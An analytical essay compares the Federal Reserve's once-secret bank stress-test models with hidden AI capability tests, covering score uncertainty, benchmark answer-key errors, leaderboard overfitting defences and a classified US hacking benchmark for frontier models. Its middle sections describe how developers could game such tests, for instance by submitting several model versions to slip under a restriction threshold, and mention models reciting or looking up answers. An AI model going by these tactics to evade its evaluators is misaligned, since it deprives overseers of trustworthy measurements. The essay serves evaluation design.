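Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the hypothetical recession it would use to test large American banks, but it kept confidential most of the calculation that turned the recession into a score. Makers of antibody tests had the opposite problem, because they knew how the laboratory would score the blood samples but never handled them. Banking associations sued over the Fed's secrecy in December 2024, and the Fed has since published its models.

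### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can survive a recession and keep lending. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

Congress ordered the yearly test after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how it works. The Fed first writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Each bank sends the Fed detailed data on its loans, investments and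 income. The Fed runs the scenario and the data through 21 models, which project loan and trading losses, income and expenses, and combine them into a forecast of the bank's capital over nine quarters. The models assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending.

The forecast determines the bank's stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends

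The buffer is at least 2.5%. The bank must hold it on top of a 4.5% minimum, according to Particle.news' *Fed Sets Final Bank-by-Bank Capital Requirements Effective Oct. 1*, and the very largest banks have a further surcharge. A bank whose capital falls below its total requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses, which get stricter as the shortfall grows.

### One bank and one changed model

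Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of capital. The Fed then revises its model of operational losses, such as those from fraud, cyberattacks and lawsuits, and the bank's projected losses rise by $1.2 billion. Ignoring taxes, the result is as follows.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Lowest projected capital | 9.0% | 8.4% |
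| Planned dividends | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Buffer | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Minimum plus buffer | 8.0%, or $16.0 billion | 8.6%, or $17.2 billion |

The bank's business and the imagined recession are the same in both columns, but the bank must now hold $1.2 billion more capital. It already has enough to meet the higher requirement, but it has less to spare for new loans or payments to shareholders.

Before the reforms, the bank could not have traced this increase to its cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Complaint Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024), filed by the associations that sued, says the Fed disclosed projected operational losses only as a total for all the banks. Operational losses made up 22% of all projected losses in 2024. The bank would have seen its projected net revenue, which is calculated after subtracting operational losses, fall, but not how much of the fall was due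 to those losses.

### Why the Fed kept its models confidential

The Fed considered full disclosure in 2017 and recognised that it would allow outside experts to find mistakes and banks to work out how much capital a new line of business would require. But the Fed also gave three reasons against disclosure, which the complaint quotes. Banks might adjust their businesses to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might all buy the assets for which the models projected low losses, and then lose money together. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating what the Fed called a "model monoculture", in which everyone overlooks the same dangers.

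The last two reasons apply even if everyone is honest. If the Fed's model underestimated losses on office buildings, honest banks that trusted it would lend too much to the buildings' owners. With several different models in use, at least some banks would probably notice the danger.

In 2019 the Fed settled on partial disclosure. It released fuller descriptions of its models, ranges of projected loss rates for different groups of loans, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with the losses its models projected for them (Federal Reserve, 2019). The loss rates covered corporate loans and credit cards, which together accounted for about half of the projected loan losses in the 2018 test. A bank could compare its own loans with the hypothetical ones to estimate roughly how the Fed would treat them, but it still could not calculate its buffer.

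### The lawsuit

Five associations filed the suit on December 24, 2024, in a federal court in Ohio. They included the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. They objected only to how the Fed set the stress tests and the buffer, not to having them.

The associations mainly argued that the models have the force of law because they determine how much capital a bank must hold. They said the Fed therefore had to publish the models and invite comments under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. They also argued that holding banks to hidden standards denied them fair notice, and that the Fed had dismissed the associations' objections in 2019 and 2020.

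Much of their evidence concerned sudden changes in the results. By one industry estimate, undisclosed changes to the 2022 test had raised the requirements of three large banks by $55 billion. In 2024 nearly a third of the banks saw their buffers rise by at least 0.7 percentage points. The Bank Policy Institute had also compared the Fed's results with those of the banks' own stress tests, which use the same scenarios. Yearly changes in the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.25, and the Fed's results were about twice as volatile.

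These figures come from groups that want lower requirements. They show that the Fed and the banks often disagreed, but not which was right. A bank's own model may give steady results because it is slow to reflect new risks. Still, the banks could make the comparison only because the Fed published its scenarios.

The complaint also said that appeals against results rarely succeeded, because a bank could hardly contest a standard it had not seen. At least one appeal has worked, when Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its buffer and the Fed agreed to recalculate it. A methodology document from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes two adjustments to the test as consistent with that decision, so the appeal seems to have changed the test itself.

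The Fed had announced its plan to open up the models the day before the associations sued. They still sued because the deadline for challenging some of the older rules was in February 2025. National Mortgage News' *Stress-test suit pause lets all sides fight another day* reported that the two sides later agreed to pause the case so that the Fed could continue its reforms. In October 2025 they asked to extend the pause, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The last document listed on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024) page is the order granting the pause. The banks therefore seem to have got most of what they wanted without a ruling on whether the secrecy was legal.

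Legal pressure evidently mattered more than any new evidence that disclosure was safe. The Fed gave an "evolving legal landscape" as its reason in the title of its December 2024 announcement, which the Federal Reserve (2025) later cited. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported disclosure but regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

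### Publishing the models

On October 24, 2025, the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to publish this information every year, to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important model change, and to answer comments on a model change before using the changed model.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who voted against the plan, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the Fed was asking whether disclosure was a good idea after it had already disclosed everything. If the comments persuaded the Fed that the drawbacks were too great, it could not make the models secret again, and its only remedy would be to change them substantially.

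The new process affected the 2026 test before the rules were final. In February the Fed voted to freeze every bank's buffer until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate and that the frozen buffers were out of date. The Fed still tested 32 banks on largely unchanged models (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. The result did not affect their buffers.

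The Fed approved the final rules 6–1 in late September, with Barr again opposed. Two provisions came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two consecutive tests. It expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao (鲍) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

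Under averaging, the hypothetical bank's buffer would rise from 3.5% to 3.8% in the first year and to 4.1% in the second, giving the bank an extra year to find half of the $1.2 billion. But a bank that had really become riskier would get the same extra year. Averaging also requires no disclosure, so the Fed could have dealt with much of the volatility while keeping its models secret.

### Compliance or gaming

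Banks answer the worry about gaming by saying that firms are supposed to adapt to rules. The Clearing House, an association that later became part of the Bank Policy Institute, told the Fed in 2018 that adapting was "obedience and compliance". The banks argue that if an accurate model shows certain loans are dangerous, a bank that sells them becomes safer, and that if the model is inaccurate, the Fed should publish it so that experts can correct it.

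But banks, like other tested firms, have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. Barr therefore expected each round of comments to lower the capital banks must hold. Academics and other outsiders can report such mistakes, but they have less money at stake and know less about what the banks own.

One of Barr's criticisms was that the new mortgage model lacked regional variation in losses. A bank that knew this could take advantage by lending more in places where house prices were likely to fall furthest, and its projected losses might barely change.

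The two sides also disagreed about whether banks could temporarily change their holdings for a test. The Clearing House said banks could not sell large loan portfolios before a test and buy them back afterwards, because such loans are hard to trade. Barr was more concerned about hedges, contracts that pay out when other investments lose money. A bank can buy and drop hedges much more easily than it can sell thousands of mortgages, so both sides may be right about the assets they had in mind.

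There is little direct evidence on how much gaming to expect. Barr noted that the Fed's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital. The complaint responded to the Fed's concern with arguments and gave no data on what banks had bought and sold. It did cite three economic studies as evidence that stress tests might be causing steep declines in lending to small businesses. If they were, banks were changing their holdings in response to the tests even while the models were secret, but this would not show that banks were exploiting errors in the models. The Chamber was also citing the studies to support its own case.

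The small fall in capital in the June 2026 test is weak evidence that banks gamed it. They had the opportunity, because they saw the proposed scenarios the previous October, more than two months before the Fed took its snapshot of their balance sheets. Normally they saw the scenario only after the snapshot. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Fed governor Lisa Cook acknowledged that the early release could encourage banks to rearrange their holdings, but said that the buffer freeze reduced the risk. Under the freeze, the results would not change banks' requirements, so they had little to gain. Barr had also called the proposed scenario mild by past standards, which may partly explain the small fall.

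For later years, the Fed proposed to take the snapshot on September 30 and publish the scenarios by October 15. This would again stop banks from preparing for a particular scenario, but they could still prepare for the models, which will be public all year.

Barr proposed that the Fed stop using the test results to set capital requirements, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, and the Fed could keep changing it to look for new dangers. But the Fed would need another way to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

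### What carries over to AI

The Fed could publish everything because its models would not help anyone break into a computer or build a weapon. An equation for mortgage losses might help a bank make its results look better, and officials who run a hacking test for AI models worry about the same kind of gaming. But they also worry that publishing the test would help attackers, and no comment process can remove that concern.

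The 2019 compromise would be easier for AI evaluators to copy than full disclosure. An evaluator could publish harmless invented tasks with sample answers and their scores, much as the Fed did with its hypothetical loans. Developers would learn how the evaluator scores answers without seeing any real test items. The Fed's concern about a monoculture is also relevant, since developers that all rely on one official test may all miss the same dangerous ability.

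Banks had better evidence for a challenge than most AI developers are likely to have, because they could run the published scenarios through their own models each year and compare the results with the Fed's. A developer that gets a single verdict from a hidden set of tasks has no such record.

They also had a binding requirement to challenge. Congress required the test by law, the Fed used it to set each bank's capital, and a bank that fell short faced automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The associations relied on those consequences to show that their members had suffered an injury and could therefore sue. An AI company that agrees to delay a model at officials' request may find it harder to identify a legal requirement to challenge, even if the delay is very expensive.

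The associations sued on their members' behalf, so no bank had to be a named plaintiff. That probably made it easier to challenge a regulator that supervises those banks all year. Frontier AI developers could also sue through an association, but there are so few of them that officials could easily guess who was complaining.

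## How much a score from an unseen test can prove

Suppose an AI developer submits a model to a government test of hacking skill. The test has 200 hidden tasks, and a model that solves 50% or more faces extra restrictions. The agency reports only that the model solved 108 tasks, or 54%. The developer has to work out what the score shows about its model and whether it has grounds to object.

### Luck and the choice of tasks

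The developer can calculate the effect of luck without any help. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the kind of task the agency cares about, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate on such tasks is roughly

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200) = 0.54 ± 0.07,

or about 47% to 61%. A model that really solves 50% of such tasks has about one chance in seven of scoring 54% or more. A model that really solves 54% has about one chance in nine of scoring below 50% and escaping the restrictions.

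More tasks would help, but the agency would need a lot of them. Suppose it wants to flag a 50% model by mistake only 5% of the time, and to flag a 54% model correctly 80% of the time. The number of tasks it needs is

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) ÷ 0.04]² ≈ 960,

nearly five times as many as it has. The FDA had the same difficulty with its 30 positive blood samples.

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the agency built its 200 tasks from 20 programs, with ten flaws to find in each. A model that understands a program will tend to find several of its flaws, and one that doesn't will tend to miss them. If the correlation between tasks on the same program is 0.2, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7, and runs from 42% to 66%. The 200 tasks provide about as much information as 71 independent ones.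 The developer can't make this correction unless the agency explains how it put the tasks together.

People who write tests also rarely choose tasks at random. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a public set of difficult expert questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts submitted over 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 or so that several leading models got wrong went on to human reviewers. A model that scores 50% on the final 2,500 can probably answer far more than half of the questions that experts would ordinarily ask. Similarly, a 54% score on hacking tasks that an agency picked for their difficulty probably understates how well the model would do on typical ones.

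### Scoring mistakes

Suppose the model actually solves 46% of the tasks, but the scoring program wrongly counts a tenth of its failures as successes. Its expected score is 46% + 0.1 × 54%, or 51.4%, which is above the threshold. If the program instead counts some successes as failures, a model capable enough to exceed the threshold can score below it.

| True success rate | Scoring mistake | Expected score | Chance of reaching 50% on 200 tasks |
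|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | None | 46% | 14% |
| 46% | A tenth of failures credited | 51.4% | 68% |
| 54% | None | 54% | 89% |
| 54% | A tenth of successes rejected | 48.6% | 37% |

With 10,000 tasks and the same faulty scoring, the 46% model would get an interval of about 50.4% to 52.4%, and the agency would be almost certain, wrongly, that the model was over the threshold.

If the developer knew the two error rates, it could work backwards. With *a* for the share of failures that the program credits and *b* for the share of successes that it rejects,

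true rate = (score − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*).

For a score of 54% with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, this gives 48.9%. But a developer that cannot see the tasks can only guess at *a* and *b*.

Some tasks may be impossible for any model, perhaps because the scoring program checks for something missing from the instructions. If 40 of the 200 tasks are like this, a model that solves 108 has solved 67.5% of the sound ones, and the threshold is really 62.5% of the sound ones. This matters less if the agency set the threshold based on how known models did on the same flawed tasks, since the faults affected those models too. But if the agency later repairs the tasks without changing the threshold, a model could pass without having improved. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, made its grading more robust in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

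### Tools, attempts and other test conditions

A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. When the research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a mostly private set of difficult mathematics problems, it lets a model write and run Python code and use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The same model would probably score lower with no code tool and a tenth of the tokens.

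Internet access can change what a task measures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that programming benchmark in a container with no network access and with each project's later history deleted, so that the model can't look up the human solution. Epoch AI does let models look up papers for FrontierMath, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. A model on a hacking test might similarly find a published attack on the program it is attacking. An agency could reasonably allow this, since real attackers have the internet too, but the developer needs to know that it did.

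Two tests with the same name may contain different questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its makers score models on all of them, while Artificial Analysis leaves out those with images and uses 2,158. Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5% but lists an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback, so the score describes a combination of two models.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how many attempts it gets and how the agency counts them. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 200 tasks, never solves 96, and solves the other 24 half the time. On a single attempt it solves 92 on average, or 46%. If the agency gives it four attempts and counts any success, it scores about 51%. If it has to succeed all four times, it scores about 41%. The agency should choose between these rules according to the danger it has in mind. An attacker who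 can keep trying needs only one success, but an attacker whose first mistake sets off an alarm needs a reliable model.

Real models are inconsistent in this way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a success in either run raised its total to eight and its score from 13% to 17%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get a whole group right.

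### What people found when they checked AI benchmarks

Scoring mistakes on the scale of the 46% example are plausible. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, used its own literature-searching agent and human experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with the official answers to 29% of the questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

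The makers had already paid people to report errors, in a scheme that ended in March 2025, and had removed every question that someone correctly flagged. After FutureHouse's review, Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, checked a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the same post. Counting experts' disagreements differently raised the rate to 25%. Competent reviewers can evidently disagree about both the answers and how often an answer key is wrong.

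The way the makers selected questions probably raised the share of faulty ones. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and leading models can answer 90% of the sound ones. If the makers keep only the questions where the models' answers don't match the official ones, they keep 95 sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones. About a third of the final set is then faulty, compared with 5% of the original. Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. An agency that wants tasks hard enough for the newest models could easily make the same mistake.

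The exam now has several successors. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated version with 1,000 questions. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the other organisation behind the exam, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, which it has been correcting with help from outside experts. Scale Labs says the aim is to give researchers an alternative once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where errors in the answer key keep even an excellent model from scoring higher. Its leaderboard gives one model 54.8% on the original, with a margin of plus or minus 1.94 points that accounts for chance but not for those errors.

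Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. OpenAI found that models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified. It also audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one task, the scoring tests required a function called get_annotation, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used a different one would fail.

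A model can also pass a broken task because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that was missing from the instructions but appeared in a later version of the real software.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had not made. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 of them to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number may be higher. The engineers also found that 9.4% of all the tasks had scoring tests that could let an incomplete solution pass. Such faults would unfairly raise a developer's hacking score, and an audit limited to tasks that models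 fail, like that of SWE-bench Verified, will tend to miss them.

By then the best models were scoring 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or familiarity with the original code. A developer therefore can't correct a score just by subtracting the broken tasks.

FrontierMath is closer to a restricted test, because Epoch AI keeps most of its problems private. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. By then, Epoch AI had published scores for several generations of models. It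 had caught some errors earlier, including faults in two problems that had wrongly denied credit to five versions of OpenAI's models, and it corrected those scores in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Outside readers found many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the questions. They could read only a few samples from FrontierMath, but a critic still reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first public example contained a nonsensical formula, and the mathematician who wrote the problem agreed. The June review shows that a custodian can find errors without opening a test to the public, but also that a custodian's first estimate can be six times too low.

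A sound task may also become unreliable over time. OSWorld tests whether models can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those sites broke the scoring and made models' results on the browser tasks 28% too low, according to the post on FutureHouse's findings. Auditors should therefore report when they checked a test as well as the error rate they found.

### How repeated scores give a hidden test away

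Each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on such a test that requires no skill. Suppose the 200 tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program contains a flaw. A developer submits 100 lists of random guesses. About half score above 50% by luck, averaging nearly 53%. The developer then combines these lists by majority vote on each question. The combined list would score about 65% on the hidden test, but only 50% on new questions. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the false gain grows roughly as √(*k* ÷ *n*).

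Random guesses won't break into a computer, so this attack would not work on practical hacking tasks. But a developer could still take advantage of luck by submitting several versions of a model. Suppose the developer wants a score below 50%, and each version has a true success rate of 54%. One version has about an 11% chance of scoring below 50%. If the results of ten versions were independent, the chance that at least one would score below 50% is about 70%. In practice, similar versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the advantage would be smaller.

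#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the tester repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is five points and scores are rounded to the nearest five. If a developer's first version gets 46%, the tester reports 45%. If the second gets 48%, the improvement is too small, so the tester reports 45% again. If the third gets 51%, the tester reports 50%. The developer never sees small fluctuations, so it can't learn from them. If lower scores were better, the tester would reverse the rule.

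Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score is then at most proportional to

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3).

The error bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so a thousandfold increase raises it only slightly. They also proved that no method can get the worst-case error below roughly √(log(*k*) ÷ *n*) for *k* submissions and *n* tasks. But the guarantee is useless for a small test. With 200 tasks and ten submissions, their full formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the reported best score is within about 50 percentage points of the true score. To guarantee accuracy within five points over 100 submissions, a tester would need around 280,000 tasks.

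Results in practice are much better than this worst case. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's scores were only slightly too favourable, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became badly misleading. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition, there was little overfitting even with the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking.

The method also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A tester would therefore have to watch for developers that submit through partners or share their results.

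#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method that uses an open practice set as well as the hidden one. The custodian compares a model's scores on the two. If they differ by less than a set tolerance, which the custodian varies slightly at random, the developer gets back only its practice score, which it already knew. Otherwise, the custodian reports the hidden score with a small random error added. After reporting a fixed number of hidden scores, the custodian stops answering.

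The number of hidden items that this needs is at most proportional to

(ln(*m* ÷ β) ÷ τ²) × √(*B* × ln(ln(*m* ÷ β) ÷ τ)),

where *m* is the number of questions the developer asks, *B* is the budget, τ is the error the custodian will tolerate, and β is the chance of exceeding it. A developer can thus ask a great many questions as long as its practice scores are usually honest.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with 10,000 hidden records, giving each a random label and 10,000 random measurements so that nobody could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst chose the 500 measurements that seemed most useful, checking each against the hidden records. The resulting program scored over 63% on those same records. With the new method, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

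#### A pass or fail instead of a score

A score on 200 tasks can take 201 values, while a pass-or-fail answer can take only two. Ten submissions can therefore produce 1,024 possible sequences of pass-or-fail answers, but about 10²³ possible sequences of scores. Dwork and colleagues show that if a developer has seen one of *N* possible sequences, the chance that its next version gets a badly misleading result is at most *N* times the chance for a version chosen in advance. For example, a model chosen in advance with a true success rate of 46% has about one chance in 20,000 of scoring 60% or more. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the chance for such a model is still at most about 5%, but after ten full scores the calculated limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

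The tester can do better by stopping at the first pass, which leaves only 11 possible sequences. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also relies on only yes-or-no answers. A developer can still pass by luck on its fifth try, so the tester has to limit the number of attempts or account for them when reporting the result.

More detailed feedback makes a reused test unreliable sooner. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that report separate scores on several criteria, and finds that even a modest number of criteria can undo much of the Ladder's protection. In the more damaging of two set-ups, simulated attackers of one language-model benchmark ranked first on the reused questions in all 250 trials, but never on fresh ones.

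But a developer told only that its model failed can't know whether the model solved 100 tasks or 190. The agency could give the developer one full score after its decision is final, and withhold any breakdown by task type until it has retired those tasks.

### What a tester should publish with a score

In the example, the agency could make its 54% far more informative without revealing a single task. It could publish a statement like this:

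> The model solved 108 of 200 tasks (54%), which we built from 20 programs. The 95% interval is 42% to 66%. It had one attempt at each task, a two-hour limit, a command line and no internet access, and its safety filters were off. Last month outside reviewers checked 50 randomly chosen tasks and their scoring, and found faults in four. Under the same conditions, an older public model solved 92 tasks.

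The developer can now see that the threshold is well inside the interval. It can repeat the conditions on its own tasks, and ask for a new run if the agency's tools were unsuitable for its model. Faults in four of the 50 tasks suggest that between about 3% and 19% of the whole set is faulty. The developer can reasonably ask whether those faults raise or lower the score, and whether the agency corrected them before scoring. Checking this requires people who can see the tasks, but they could be referees from outside the agency.

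Epoch AI already publishes much of this for FrontierMath, including its prompt, tools, limits, number of problems, 12 sample problems and a dated list of corrections. It also discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. This disclosure let readers ask whether OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company had seen. Among the hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those available to OpenAI and 55% of those held back. Epoch AI found that this 30-point gap was not statistically significant, because there were only 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier shown a similar gap on the same problems, so the held-back ones may simply be easier.

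Including an older model in the agency's statement helps because the developer can run that model too. If it solves 46% of the developer's own practice tasks, the same share it solved of the hidden tasks, the two sets are probably about equally hard. If the older model's abilities are already well known, publishing its score would also reveal little to an attacker looking for the best public hacking tool.

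The agency can learn more by comparing the models task by task. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, 28 were solved only by the new model, 12 were solved only by the old one, and the other 160 had the same result for both. The new model's lead is then 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. If the agency compared only the two totals, as though each model had taken a different set of 200 tasks, the interval would be about −2 to 18, and it couldn't rule out that the models were equally good. The agency can publish the counts of 28 and 12 without identifying any of the tasks.

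## The classified benchmark for frontier AI models

The US government has released almost none of this information about its own test of hacking skill. Outsiders have the text of Executive Order 14409, a few remarks by officials, and news reports citing people briefed on private meetings.

### What the order sets up

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June 2 order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The center is a progressive think tank that opposes how the administration has used its powers over AI.

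The order, as printed in the Federal Register, told the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) to build "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", one that the government wants to examine before anyone else gets it. The Commerce Department, where CAISI was already testing AI models, got only a consulting role.

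The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. None of them can veto it. The wording doesn't make entirely clear whether the director determines only the threshold or also which models exceed it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets it as including the models. If so, one official has both powers. The TSA also has both powers over baggage scanners, but a laboratory outside the agency runs the tests.

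Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives no criteria for what is appropriate and does not mention sharing the tasks or the method. According to The Next Web, the threshold is also classified, and officials disclose it only to developers, again "as appropriate".

The departments' other assignment was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

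Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. The order also sets no limit on how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered.

One clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, explained that mandatory licensing would have needed either an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. But the clause does not stop officials from using other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access.

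In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out several ways the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new money.

### From submission to verdict

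A developer first has to work out whether its model is likely to be covered. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that people briefed on the finished framework said it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They also said it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

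This definition fits awkwardly with the order. A fixed threshold on a hacking test should cover every model that exceeds it, however many do. But whether a model is "state of the art" depends on its rivals, so a model might qualify in June and no longer qualify by December, even though it can hack as well as before. "National security risk" could also include help with biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark doesn't measure. The framework may combine these conditions sensibly, such as by running the classified test only on models that already look exceptional, but a developer outside the process cannot tell.

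Some earlier rules used a threshold that a developer could calculate for itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, mentions a previous federal threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training. A rough rule is that training takes six operations per token of text for each of the model's weights. If a model uses a trillion weights on every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens, the total is

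6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶.

The developer knows both figures before training starts. But the total is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a small amount of further training can add new ones.

De Mooy therefore suggests using a public number only to decide which models need a review. The hacking test itself could stay classified. American export controls have worked in a similar way for decades, combining published limits on measures such as encryption key length and computer performance with secret methods of assessment. A developer could still train a model just below the limit to avoid the test. Officials could reduce this problem by setting the limit low, but they would then have to test some harmless models.

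In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late makes the result more relevant, since further training can change what a model can do, but the company gets the result after spending most of the money. A finished model also usually comes with safety filters, and its score may depend heavily on whether the testers switch them off.

During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the developer may be unable to repeat the government's tests on its own model during the wait, when it would most want to. If the limit applies to government employees, it protects the developer's secrets. The order requires protection for confidential material and intellectual property, but the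 Congressional Research Service warned that companies might face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own safety tests.

After a test, the developer needs someone who is allowed to read the result. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that most staff at AI companies do not have security clearances. If the reasons for the result are classified, a security chief with clearance cannot tell engineers without one which of the model's capabilities to reduce.

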